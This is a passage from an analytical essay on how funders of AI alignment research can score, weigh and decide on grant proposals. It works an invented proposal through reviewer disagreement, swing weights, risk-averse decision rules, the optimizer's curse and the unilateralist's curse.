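Reviewers who all ranked applicants by counting their publications would agree perfectly, whether or not the count predicted good work. But low reliability limits predictive validity, which is how well scores forecast results. The correlation between an average score and any outcome can't normally exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If the average score from three NIH reviewers has a reliability of 0.2, that limit is about 0.45.

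The case for the validity of review scores rests largely on a study by Li and Agha, presented in *Does peer review choose the best science?* They analysed 137,215 NIH grants from 1980 to 2008 and compared funded projects only with each other, because funding itself helps people publish. A score one standard deviation worse went with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* re-examined the same data for grants that scored in the best fifth, and found that the scores did little to distinguish more productive projects from less productive ones.

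Both results can be true, because reviewers may be able to tell a weak project from a decent one and still be unable to rank the good ones. Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, cite some studies that found no relationship between scores and later success and others that found a weak one. In one comparison, the best rejected applicants later earned more citations than an equal number of winners. The organisers of the 2014 NeurIPS experiment similarly found that scores predicted later citations for the papers the conference rejected but not for those it accepted.

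Scores can be useful even when reviewers agree little. Bornmann (2014), in *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review*, studied a service on which biologists and doctors recommend published papers. Raters agreed little about how good a paper was, but papers with better ratings were still more likely to be among the most cited. However, these were finished papers, which are easier to rate than proposals.

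Citations are a doubtful measure of success for alignment grants. If H1 happens, it will probably be because many developers read the team's paper and used the method, so the paper may be cited thousands of times. A funder that judged reviewers by how often the papers they favored were cited would then reward the ones who had missed the danger.

### What an average hides

On the LTFF's scale from −5 to +5, a proposal with scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and −5 averages 3.0, the same as a proposal with five scores of 3. Both would have cleared the fund's 2023 threshold of 2.9. But four reviewers think the first proposal is superb and one thinks it is about as harmful as a project can be, while all five think the second is fairly good.

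A funder should report the standard deviation along with the average, since it is 4 in the divided case and 0 in the unanimous one. The funder should also report how many reviewers gave a score below zero, because scores can vary without any reviewer expecting net harm. For example, scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 also average 3.0, but none of those reviewers thinks the project would do net harm.

The same thing happens in the invented proposal. The table shows the net value of the project for each reviewer's probability of H1, with every other input fixed and with weights that the next section explains:

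| Reviewer's probability of H1 | Net value of the project |
|---|---|
| 2% | +15.9 |
| 5% | +13.5 |
| 10% | +9.5 |
| 25% | −2.5 |
| 60% | −30.5 |

The average is +1.2, which looks like a verdict that the project hardly matters. None of the reviewers believes that. Three expect it to do a good deal of good, one expects slight harm, and one expects serious harm. (The pooled probability of 12.5% gives a higher net value, because that way of combining the answers gives less influence to the 60%.)

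Keeping the other inputs fixed probably exaggerates the split. A reviewer who thinks developers quickly adopt academic methods should expect more benefit from oversight as well as more harm from faster capability progress, and the two would partly offset each other. In a real review, the funder should calculate the proposal's net value separately for each reviewer, using all of that reviewer's answers.

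If each reviewer is equally likely to be correct, +1.2 is still the right estimate, and a funder that had to decide immediately could reasonably use it. But the average doesn't show how much the funder could gain by investigating. If it could learn which reviewer was right, it would fund the project in three cases and refuse it in two, and the expected effect would rise from +1.2 to +7.8. If all five reviewers had correctly estimated +1.2, the funder would gain nothing by investigating.

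### Finding out why reviewers disagree

The reviewer who said 60% may have misread the question, may know something the others don't, or may have a different view of how AI develops. Each calls for a different response, so it is worth spending an hour to find out which.

If the disagreement comes from noise, a reviewer's answer will change for no good reason. The funder can check by asking again a few weeks later, without showing the reviewer the earlier answer. If 60% becomes 15% and the reviewer can't say why, neither number is very reliable. The right remedies are averaging over more reviewers and asking a clearer question. Asking the dissenter to defend the original answer could make things worse, because people can usually find reasons for a number once they have committed to it.

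Averaging does the most damage when one reviewer knows something the others don't. Suppose the dissenter has tried something close to the team's method and seen a small model's general scores jump. The four reviewers who gave lower numbers hadn't seen this result, so their estimates don't count as evidence against it. The funder should ask the dissenter for reasons, pass them to the others and collect new estimates. If the evidence is good, most of the panel should move towards 60%, but if it came from one lucky run, the dissenter should lower their estimate.

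This is harder when the knowledge is confidential. Some of the people best able to judge H1 work for AI companies and can't reveal what their employers have tried. They could still name a test that the applicants should run before getting the full grant. The result would give everyone evidence they can see, without the reviewer revealing anything confidential.

Disagreements that come from different views of AI are the hardest to resolve, because discussing the proposal further won't settle them. A reviewer who accepts Nielsen's argument that making AI easier to control mainly brings dangerous power sooner will object to most successful alignment work. The funder can often recognise this from the reviewer's other scores. A reviewer who marks down every proposal for training models probably objects to the whole approach, while one who marks down only this proposal has probably noticed a problem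 specific to it.

If reviewers disagree about the approach, the funder's board should decide once whether to support it, and record the arguments. Otherwise two nearly identical proposals could get opposite decisions because they went to different reviewers. If a fifth of a large pool of reviewers are sceptical and each proposal gets five reviewers at random, 33% of proposals will have no sceptic. The board may decide wrongly, but applicants will at least know its policy and critics can argue with it.

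### Vetoes, champions and lotteries

A veto lets one reviewer block a proposal. It is an obvious safeguard when a single mistake could be disastrous, but it also gives great power to whoever is most easily alarmed. Suppose each of five reviewers would wrongly see a disaster in 10% of safe proposals and correctly see one in 50% of dangerous proposals, and that they make their mistakes independently. The results depend heavily on how many objections it takes to block a proposal:

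| Objections needed | Safe proposals blocked | Dangerous proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 97% |
| 2 | 8% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 50% |

In a round of 100 proposals with five dangerous ones, requiring two objections instead of one would save about 31 safe proposals and let through roughly one more dangerous one. That is probably a good trade if the dangerous proposal is a method that might slightly speed up AI development, but clearly a bad one if it is research that could help someone make a pandemic virus.

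A funder can avoid much of this problem by letting a single objection pause a proposal instead of rejecting it. The objector would have to write down what could go wrong and how, and someone who had not scored the proposal would decide whether the argument is sound. This takes more time, but only for proposals that draw an objection. It also discourages reviewers from using a veto against work they merely find dull.

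A champion rule does the reverse and funds a proposal if one reviewer is enthusiastic enough. Its supporters hope to save unusual ideas that a committee would reject by averaging its scores. Their concern may be justified, since Schweiger and colleagues cite evidence that European Research Council panels were biased against applicants with a history of risky research. Whether disagreement helps identify good unusual ideas is less clear. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* found that, among 227 funded biomedical applications, those with better average scores earned more citations, but disagreement made no difference. However, these applications were the successful 11% of a larger group, and most of the proposals that a champion rule would save are among the rejected ones.

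A champion rule is dangerous when a project might do harm, even if it helps funders find good ideas. With the table's numbers, each reviewer misses half of the dangerous proposals. The chance that at least one of the five misses a given danger is 97%, and that reviewer may be the champion. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. If any one of several well-meaning people can act alone, the one who most overestimates the benefits is likely to act. The problem also arises between funders, because an applicant whom four funders reject as harmful can still go to a fifth. A funder could reasonably let a champion overrule low scores for merit, but not a majority that expects net harm.

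Lotteries suit proposals that reviewers can't reliably rank against each other. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*, Forscher and colleagues suggest drawing lots among proposals that pass a threshold of sound method, and Pier and her co-authors recommend much the same. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded some of its grants this way since 2013. A partial lottery saves panels hours of arguing over tiny differences in score, and it makes the role that luck already played more explicit.

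A lottery doesn't help settle a dispute about whether a project is harmful. If two of five reviewers think the invented proposal would do net harm, entering it in a draw gives it a chance of funding without anyone learning whether they are right. The funder should resolve or refuse such cases first, and draw lots only among proposals it would be content to fund. Partial grants have a similar limit. *Funding decision making systems* discusses a proposal to give each applicant a percentage of the requested sum that rises with the ratings, so that a small error in the score makes only a small difference to the grant. But if a project might do harm, a partial grant could still pay for the dangerous part of the work.

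Random selection would also give funders a fair comparison between projects they funded and projects they didn't, which they otherwise lack. If a funder had 40 borderline proposals and funded 20 by lot, it could check three years later how many of the other 20 went ahead anyway and what became of the ideas. Twenty in each group is too few to detect a rare harm, but enough to estimate roughly how often rejected teams find the money elsewhere.

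## Weighing harm against benefit and testing the result

To judge whether the invented proposal is worth funding, the funder has to weight each effect by how much it would matter. The pooled probabilities alone don't show whether a 20% chance that developers use the method for oversight makes up for a 5% chance of false reassurance.

These are swing weights, as in the drug models, but here each effect either happens or doesn't, so the swing is the difference between the two. Suppose the funder's board gives 100 points to B1 (adoption for oversight) and weights the other effects relative to it, with 10 for B2 (useful negative results), 80 for H1 (faster general capability), 120 for H2 (false reassurance) and 5 for H3 (diverted researchers). By giving H1 80 points, the board accepts that five cases of H1 would cancel out four of B1.

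### Whose values the weights express

Drug regulators traditionally made unstated assumptions about how much harm patients would accept in return for a benefit, and rarely asked them, according to *Quantifying benefit-risk preferences for new medicines in rare disease patients and caregivers*. Researchers now ask patients directly. In a discrete choice experiment, one of the methods that CIOMS covers, patients choose repeatedly between hypothetical treatments, and analysts use the choices to work out how much of one effect patients would trade for another. *The value of quantitative patient preferences in regulatory benefit-risk assessment* points out that the results can serve as weights, and that regulators can use them to compare their own tolerance for risk with patients'.

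Regulators don't all use these studies. In *Design, Conduct, and Use of Patient Preference Studies*, American regulators named several decisions, mainly about medical devices, that took patients' preferences into account. European regulators said they seldom received such studies and did not consider them systematically.

The weights can depend heavily on who sets them. *Applying reflective multicriteria decision analysis to understand the value of therapeutic alternatives* asked several groups in Spain to weight the criteria for judging treatments for anaemia in pregnancy and around childbirth. Hospital pharmacists gave comparative safety 24% of the total weight, while patients and their representatives gave it about half that, 12.4%.

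An alignment funder can't run the same kind of survey, because almost everyone is at risk, including people who aren't born yet. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, but gave developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for dealing with them. Patients know their own disease, but most members of the public can't judge how bad it would be for a capability to arrive a year early, and specialists disagree about it too. A regulator can also approve a drug for patients who accept its risks, but a funder can't confine the effects of a published training method to volunteers.

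The board can at least avoid letting people with a stake in the answer set the weights. Technical reviewers know more than others about how likely H1 is, but not about how much it should count. *The philosophy of pharmaceutical regulation* argues similarly that whether to accept uncertainty about drugs is purely a matter of preference, not a scientific problem. Reviewers could reasonably supply the probabilities, while a board that includes people from outside AI research sets the weights. The board should publish the weights before it sees any proposals and use the same ones for the whole round. People outside the board still wouldn't have a vote, but they could object to specific weights.

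### The sums for the invented proposal

Multiplying each probability by its weight gives:

| Effect | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1. Adoption for oversight | 20% | +100 | +20 |
| B2. Useful negative results | 50% | +10 | +5 |
| H1. Faster general capability | 12.5% | −80 | −10 |
| H2. False reassurance | 5% | −120 | −6 |
| H3. Diverted researchers | 30% | −5 | −1.5 |
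| **Net** | | | **+7.5** |

The expected benefit is 25 and the expected harm is 17.5, so the expected effect is +7.5. The chance of backfire takes longer to work out, because it depends on which effects happen together. If all five are independent, the calculation is:

| Benefits that happen | Chance | Harms that would outweigh them | Chance of those harms | Chance of backfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
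| Neither | 40% | Any | 41.8% | 16.7% |
| B2 only | 40% | H1 or H2 | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| B1, with or without B2 | 20% | H2 | 5% | 1.0% |

The last column adds up to about 24%. The project also has a 52% chance of doing more good than harm and a 23% chance of having no effect.

About 10 of the 24 percentage points come from cases with a small loss, where H3 is the only thing that happens. A few researchers change topic, nothing else comes of the project, and the world is 5 points worse off. The chance of losing more than 50 points is 13.6%.

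The effects probably aren't independent. B1 and H1 both require a leading developer to adopt the method, and a developer that uses it for one purpose may well use it for the other. If H1 could happen only alongside B1, the chance of backfire would fall to 16%, because B1 would nearly always offset H1. If the two could never happen together, the chance would rise to 26%.

The expected effect is +7.5 in all of these cases. H1 has a 12.5% chance of subtracting 80 points, so it lowers the expected effect by 10 whether or not B1 tends to happen at the same time. Dependence changes how often the good and bad effects coincide, but not their average sizes.

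This is true only if the weights are additive. Suppose better oversight would halve the damage from faster capability, so that H1 subtracts 40 points instead of 80 when B1 also happens. The expected effect is then +8.5 if the two are independent and +12.5 if H1 happens only when B1 does. A board that expects such an interaction should give the combination of B1 and H1 its own weight.

### What would reverse the answer

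A sensitivity analysis gives these break-even points, where the expected effect reaches zero:

| Input | Value used | The project becomes a bad bet |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of B1 | 20% | below 12.5% |
| Probability of H1 | 12.5% | above 21.9% |
| Probability of H2 | 5% | above 11.25% |
| Weight of B1 | 100 | below 62.5 |
| Weight of H1 | 80 | above 140 |
| Weight of H2 | 120 | above 270 |
| Weights of all harms together | × 1 | above × 1.43 |

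No probability of B2 or H3 would change the sign, so the funder needn't spend more time on them. H1 deserves the most attention, since two of the five reviewers put it above 22%. The 5% estimate for H2 is less reliable than it looks, because it is the product of three guesses. Raising each guess by a third takes it to almost 12%, which is enough to change the sign.

The limit of 1.43 on the harm weights is also uncomfortably low. The weights that the Spanish pharmacists and patients gave to safety differed by a factor of nearly two, and two sensible boards could easily differ as much over AI.

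Changing one input at a time can make a result look safer than it is. The expected effect is +2.5 if B1 falls to 15% and +3.1 if H1 rises to 18%, but −1.9 if both happen. The funder should therefore also test a few pessimistic but plausible combinations.

The funder should also consider harms and benefits that the table leaves out. For example, after the Hugging Face break-in, some people argued that safety work that prevents small accidents might also prevent the public alarm that leads to regulation. Any omitted harm that lowers the expected score by more than 7.5 points, such as a 10% chance of losing 80 points, would reverse the answer, though omitted benefits could offset it.

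A single weight for H2 also hides how much its severity could vary. Suppose 99% of cases of false reassurance would do 120 points of harm, as before, but the other 1% would be disasters that do 20,000. The average harm from H2 rises to about 319 points and the expected effect of the project falls to −2.4, because of an outcome with a 1-in-2,000 chance. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that built a model for comparing charitable projects, similarly found throughout its results that rare combinations of extreme values accounted for much of the expected value, even for fairly ordinary projects. For projects meant to prevent human extinction, which the model allows to backfire, 150,000 simulations weren't enough to settle whether the average was positive or negative.

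Rethink Priorities also warns that correlations it had not modelled could reverse its conclusions. If projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where the most was at stake, their expected value might be massively negative. Here the probability of a harm is connected with its size, which makes this different from the link between B1 and H1. For example, suppose developers are equally likely to be racing each other or not. H1 has a 5% chance and a weight of 40 points if they aren't racing, and a 20% chance and a weight of 120 if they are. The average probability is still 12.5% and the average weight is still 80, but the expected harm from H1 is 13 instead of 10, and the project's expected effect drops to +4.5. Reviewers who give one probability and a board that gives one weight would miss this, but they could catch it by answering separately for each scenario.

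### Rules more cautious than expected value

So far the funder has simply added everything up and checked whether the total is above zero. Many people would want more protection against harm, and they could choose among several rules:

| Rule | Possible setting | Invented proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Above zero | +7.5, passes |
| Extra weight on harm | Every harm counts double | −10, fails |
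| Cap on backfire | At most 20% | 24%, fails |
| Veto for irreversible harm | At most a 1-in-1,000 chance of an irreversible catastrophe | Depends on the worst cases of H2 |

**Expected value.** Over many independent grants of similar size, good and bad luck roughly cancel, so a funder that follows expected value will almost certainly do more good than one that follows any other rule. Such a funder also has no reason to count a harm twice. But following expected value can lead to choices that most people find reckless. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* compares a 99% chance of saving 10 people with a 1% chance of saving 1,200. The gamble has the higher expected value, 12 lives against 9.9. A 1-in-100-billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion people also has an expected value of 12 lives, but few people would take it. A funder that follows expected value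 will tend to favour whichever applicant describes the largest possible future benefit.

The moral case for giving harm extra weight is that the people at risk never agreed to the risk. Many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to fail to prevent an equal one. However, a rule that doubles every harm would reject a project that was certain to do 100 points of good and 80 of harm, even though the project would leave the world 20 points better off.

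The funder can avoid this by giving extra weight only to outcomes in which the project does harm overall. The invented proposal then passes if such losses count less than 1.57 times as much as gains. If H1 happens only alongside B1, the limit rises to 2.27. So a cautious funder has to find out how the effects are connected, which it could ignore if it cared only about expected value.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, defends a more general version. She starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. Take a gamble with a 20% chance of 2 units of good, a 40% chance of 3 and a 40% chance of 6. Its expected value is

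2 + 0.8 × (3 − 2) + 0.4 × (6 − 3) = 4.

A cautious person might square the probabilities, which gives

2 + 0.64 × (3 − 2) + 0.16 × (6 − 3) = 3.12.

Buchak thinks either person can be rational. Squaring the probabilities for the invented proposal gives −19.6, far below the zero for doing nothing. Much milder caution is enough to reject it. Using a power of 1.2 instead of 2, which treats an even chance of something better as about a 44% chance, already makes the result slightly negative.

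Rethink Priorities found something similar when it applied several kinds of risk aversion to existing causes. Even a slight aversion to spending money that achieves nothing or does harm made the riskier projects against existential risk worse than doing nothing. Safer existential-risk projects were still better than doing nothing under slight aversion, but not under moderate aversion. An ordinary expected-value calculation favours a gamble to save 1,000 people over saving 10 for certain once the gamble's chance of success passes 1%. According to one of the models, a donor who required a 3% chance before taking that gamble would reject every existential-risk project in the study. These results depend heavily on guesses about how long the benefits would last, but they suggest that the choice of decision rule can matter as much as the estimates.

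Another objection is that this kind of caution is about the donor rather than the world. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) imagine a coin toss that gives the world 10 units of good on heads and none on tails. Option A adds 10 units either way, for a total of 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20 on tails, for a total of 10 or slightly more than 20. B is better for the world because both options have an even chance of leaving it with 10, and B's other outcome is higher than A's. But a donor who dislikes risk in their own impact will choose A, because it guarantees a difference of 10.

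The same attitude can make a group of donors do worse. In another of their examples, two donors can each save two lives for certain, with a small harm as a side effect, or take a gamble that causes no harm and saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. The donors therefore save four lives in total whether they both choose the certain option or both gamble, but choosing the certain option also causes the small harm twice.

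This is a good reason for funders not to judge each grant in isolation, though the example relies on one gamble succeeding exactly when the other fails. Alignment grants that share an assumption may fail together, and then caution protects the world as well as the donor's record. Greaves and her co-authors claim only that such caution can't come purely from wanting the world to be better, not that it is immoral. A funder that believes it has a special duty not to cause harm can accept their argument and still keep its rule.

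Caution about the world as a whole might favour risky alignment research. Buchak points out that a cautious person may put all their money into one charity if it works as insurance against a danger that already exists. Alignment research is supposed to be most useful if AI systems turn out to be hard to control, but false reassurance would also do the most damage in that case.

Some people worry more about not knowing the odds than about bad odds. One rule for them calculates the expected effect under the most hopeful and the least hopeful probabilities and takes a weighted average of the two. The reviewers' answers for H1 put the project's expected effect between −30.5 and +15.9. With a quarter of the weight on the hopeful end, the result is −18.9. Dropping the highest and lowest reviewers changes it to +1.5. A rule that depends this much on the two most extreme reviewers isn't suitable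 for a panel of five.

**A cap on the probability of backfire** is easy to explain and check, and no promise of an enormous benefit can get round it. But it ignores the size of the harm, so applicants can gain by leaving out small harms. The invented proposal fails a 20% cap at 24%, but it would have passed at 14.5% if the applicants had left H3 out of the table. It is better to limit the chance of a large loss, as the AI Risk Mitigation Fund tries to do. The chance of losing more than 50 points doesn't change much if somebody forgets H3. It still depends on how the effects are connected, and falls from 13.6% to 4.6% if H1 happens only alongside B1.

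**A veto for irreversible harm.** A funder can learn from a mistake and compensate for it only if enough of the world survives, so a veto is attractive for research that could help cause a pandemic or let a dangerous system escape. But a researcher can't unpublish a paper, so almost any grant could do something irreversible, and a strict veto would stop nearly all research. The funder has to specify how bad and how likely a harm must be to trigger the veto. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the version of the proposal with a 1-in-2,000 chance of disaster would pass, although its expected effect is −2.4. A veto can therefore supplement the other calculations but can't replace them. The funder also has to apply the veto to the comparator, because refusing a grant may allow an irreversible harm that the research would have prevented.

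All of the cautious rules also hurt people, because they block useful projects. If a funder doubles every harm and rejects a hundred proposals like this one, it gives up 750 points of expected good. About twenty of those projects would have led a developer to catch errors that other checks had missed. Nobody will identify the people those projects would have protected, but a grant that goes wrong may end up in the news. Funders who care about their reputation will therefore tend to be too cautious.

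This objection is weaker when a funder has plenty of other good proposals. If the next one on the list costs the same and has an expected effect of +6, rejecting the invented proposal loses 1.5 points instead of 7.5. A funder with as many applicants as AISI could often reject a worrying project without losing much. The objection is much stronger against a rule that excludes a whole type of research, because then no similar project replaces the rejected one.

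### Why the best-looking proposals disappoint

Even honest and careful estimates tend to be too high for the proposals a funder chooses. Some estimates are too high by chance and others too low, and proposals whose estimates are too high are more likely to reach the top of the list. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this problem its name.

Suppose three proposals are equally good and the estimates of their value have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will exceed the true value by 0.85 on average. With 30 such proposals the excess is about 2, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* notes. The excess is smaller when the proposals differ in value, because the best one often wins on merit, but it doesn't shrink as fast as the paper first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader found an error in their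 simulation. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and still overestimates its value by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 for this overestimate.

The statistician Andrew Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that a choice may be perfectly sensible even though it is a mistake to believe the estimate that led to it. A funder that believes such estimates can still make bad decisions, because it compares them with a fixed threshold. Among the proposals that pass, benefits will tend to be smaller and harms more likely than the reviewers expected.

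The remedy is to pull each score towards the average for similar proposals. If both the true values and the errors follow a bell curve,

adjusted score = m + R × (s − m),

where s is the proposal's score, m is the average score and R is the reliability of the scores. Suppose that proposals of this type have an average expected effect of −4. If reliability is 0.72, the figure for a panel of five in the earlier example, the invented proposal's +7.5 becomes +4.3. If the score came from one reviewer with a reliability of 0.34, it would become −0.1.

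If the five reviewers share a misconception, as in the second panel of that example, only about half of the variation in their average scores reflects real differences in quality. Replacing 0.72 with that fraction gives +1.8.

The adjustment can also change how proposals rank. Suppose the average score is zero. A speculative project scores +20 with a reliability of 0.3, and a more familiar one scores +12 with a reliability of 0.8. Their adjusted scores are +6 and +9.6, so the familiar project moves ahead.

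*Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) describes a version of this for ordinary scientific merit. A statistical model estimates each proposal's expected rank, with a range that has a 50% chance of containing the true rank. The budget determines a provisional funding line. Proposals whose ranges cross it are candidates for a lottery, unless there is enough money to fund them all.

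*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls the solution "rather straightforward", and the mathematics is, but choosing the average is hard because alignment funders have no record of how past projects turned out. An average of −4 is a pessimistic guess about the whole field. A more optimistic funder could choose +10, which would raise the hypothetical proposal's score instead of lowering it. The average may also not apply to an unusual proposal. For now, the best a funder can do is try several plausible averages and trust a decision more if it stays the same under all of them. Even a rough adjustment is probably better than none, because leaving the scores unadjusted amounts to assuming that R is 1.

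### Many small bets

The LTFF manager doubted that anyone could be more than 60–70% sure that a single project would do good in the long term. The invented proposal falls within that range, with a 68% chance of doing more good than harm if it has any effect. If the manager is right, a 20% cap on the chance of backfire would reject nearly every project that was likely to have any effect.

The manager hoped that if a funder made many such bets, the gains would outnumber the losses. Suppose each of 100 grants has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. The average total is +20 units. If the grants are independent, the chance that the whole portfolio does more harm than good is 1.7%.

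Grants that rest on the same assumption aren't independent, though. Suppose all 100 assume, for example, that developers will use better oversight tools to be more careful instead of to move faster, and that this has a 75% chance of being true. If it is true, each grant has a 70% chance of doing good, and if it is false, only 30%. Each grant still has a 60% chance overall, and the expected total is still +20. But the chance that the portfolio does net harm is now 25%, and making 1,000 grants instead of 100 wouldn't reduce it.

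One very large grant can have a similar effect. If one of the 100 independent grants has fifty times the impact of each of the others, whether good or bad, the chance that the whole portfolio does net harm is about 40%, almost exactly the chance that this one grant does harm.

The manager guessed that a grantmaker makes a fair number of bets, that one or a few may well dominate, and that the bets are highly correlated, though not close to perfectly. If so, a funder shouldn't defend a doubtful grant by saying its mistakes will even out.

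Spreading the money across different approaches helps if they would fail for different reasons. Buchak shows that a cautious donor gains nothing by splitting money between two equally promising charities that always succeed or fail together, and gains the most if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. In the example, dividing the 100 grants between two approaches with separate assumptions lowers the chance of net harm only from 25% to about 23%, although the worst losses become less likely. Dividing them among ten lowers the chance to about 8%. Ten approaches with separate assumptions may be hard to find, because nearly all alignment research assumes that advanced AI is coming and that technical work can make it safer. A small fund can't support ten approaches well on its own, but if other funders already put most of their money into one approach, Buchak's reasoning suggests that a cautious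 fund should back a different one.

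## Deciding whether to fund, change or refuse a proposal

The invented proposal's score of +7.5 is positive but could easily turn negative. Besides funding the project as written or refusing it, the funder could pay for the first few months and decide about the rest later, ask the team to change the project, or wait for better evidence.

An alignment funder could limit a team to small models or limit who gets the finished method, just as the FDA can approve a drug at a lower dose or only for certain patients.

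Changing a project works when it can achieve its benefit without the part that causes harm. Alignment techniques differ in how much they help misuse, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue, so it's worth asking applicants whether a technique that helps misuse less would work. Waiting makes sense when a test could settle the reviewers' disagreement. If neither changing the project nor waiting would help, the funder should refuse any project that has a negative expected effect or exceeds the funder's limit on catastrophic risk.

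### Withholding the recipe

Suppose the team in the invented proposal agrees to withhold its training recipe, meaning the code, data and settings needed to repeat the training. It would still publish its results and failures, and outsiders could test the finished model online. A developer that wanted to use the method for oversight could get the recipe under a contract.

The reviewers estimate that this would halve the probability of H1 (faster general capability) to 6.25%. It would also lower B1 (adoption for oversight) from 20% to 17%, because some developers wouldn't bother with the contract. With everything else unchanged, the expected effect is

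17 + 5 − 5 − 6 − 1.5 = +9.5.

For the revised proposal, the harms could count 1.76 times as much before the net score turned negative, compared with 1.43 times for the original. If the effects are independent, the chance of losing more than 50 points falls from 13.6% to 9.1%. The chance of backfire falls only from 24% to 21%, so a funder that caps it at 20% would still refuse, mainly because of H3 (diverted researchers).

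The redesign is only 2 points better than the original, and a small error could cancel the gain. It disappears if B1 falls to 15% instead of 17%, if H1 falls only to 8.75%, or if H2 (false reassurance) rises from 5% to 6.7%. The rise in H2 is quite possible because outsiders who can't repeat the training are less likely to find its flaws, and developers may then trust a check that nobody has examined properly. Secrecy also slows researchers who want to improve the method, and they may be the people most interested in oversight.

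A promise to withhold is also hard to enforce. People change jobs and take what they know with them, students need publications, and some universities refuse any restriction on publishing. Suppose the 6.25% holds only if nothing leaks, and a leak would return H1 to 12.5%. The leak wouldn't raise B1, because cautious developers would avoid a stolen recipe. The project would be worth +4.5 after a leak, so the redesign beats the original only if the chance of a leak is below 40%.

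Other people may also work out the secret themselves. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), perhaps only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, when staff at the magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it. Merely announcing that a training method works gives competitors a good reason to look for it.

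A one-year embargo might be a better condition than permanent secrecy. In the invented example, a company would develop a similar method about a year later anyway, so most of the harm in H1 comes from that first year. An embargo is also easier to keep, and it eventually lets outsiders check the work. But it would delay some of the benefit, and publication could still give the method to that company's competitors when the embargo ended.

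### Paying for a test first

The reviewers disagree about H1 partly because nobody has measured how the method affects a model's general abilities. The funder could pay for six months of work in which the team trains the same small model with and without the method, and hold back the rest of the money until it sees the result.

How much this helps depends on how well the test distinguishes between the two possibilities. A "bad result" here is a clear rise in general scores. The table assumes that the funder refuses the rest of the grant after a bad result, that the test itself does no good or harm, and that the team publishes nothing until the funder decides.

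| Test | Bad result if H1 is going to happen | Bad result if it isn't | H1 after a bad result | H1 after a good result | Expected effect of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | +7.5 |
| Weak | 60% | 30% | 22% | 7.5% | +7.6 |
| Strong | 90% | 20% | 39% | 1.8% | +11.5 |

The weak test is almost worthless because a bad result lowers the project's estimated value only to −0.3, so refusing the project then saves very little. The strong test adds 4 points because a bad result would lower the estimate to −14. Before paying for a test, a funder should therefore ask its reviewers what they would conclude from each possible result, since a test that wouldn't change anyone's mind only causes delay.

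The applicants also have a reason to get a favorable result, since the rest of their funding depends on it. Another laboratory could run the test instead, though it would need time to learn the method.

### When one funder can act alone

Refusing a harmful project achieves little if another funder pays for it. This is the unilateralist's curse again, because the most optimistic funder decides whether the project goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues compare it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Random errors can cause this even if nobody is selfish or biased.

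Suppose five funders consider a project that would really do 10 points of harm. Their estimates are correct on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Any one funder has a 16% chance of wrongly scoring the project above zero. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

1 − 0.84⁵ = 58%.

With ten funders it is 82%. The table compares this with two other rules, and adds a project that would really do 10 points of good:

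| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one funder can pay | 58% | Almost 100% |
| A majority must approve | 3% | 97% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 42% |

The last row is the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic funder decides.

A funder can protect itself without talking to anyone by requiring a higher score when others could also fund the proposal. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much higher, assuming that the true values of projects average zero and vary as much as the errors do. With errors of 10 points, a funder should require at least +5.4 if there are two potential funders, including itself, and +10 if there are four. The invented proposal would pass with two funders but fail with four. The redesigned version, at +9.5, would narrowly fail with four.

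Majority voting does much better in the table, but real funders have different aims and deadlines and are unlikely to accept a binding vote. Sharing refusals is more practical. A funder that rejects a project as possibly harmful could send its reasons to the others, with the applicants' consent. Each should record its own score before reading those reasons, because otherwise five funders may repeat the first one's opinion.

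Joint review helps much less if the funders make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that all five rely on a false assumption that raises every estimate by 20 points. A majority would then approve the harmful project 22% of the time, compared with 3% if the funders erred independently. If the false assumption instead lowers every estimate by 20 points, a majority would approve the good project 78% of the time, compared with 92%. This is the best argument for letting funders disagree, and it applies especially in alignment, where many reviewers know each other.

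Some historical cases also support acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access presumably thought he shouldn't. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scholars in the past were too deferential. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats their concession as a serious weakness in the argument. Both positions depend on which cases people remember, since nobody has a full list.

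For most alignment grants, funders should share their reasons but decide independently. A joint pause is easier to justify for the few projects that could cause a catastrophe. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

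### Stanford's review

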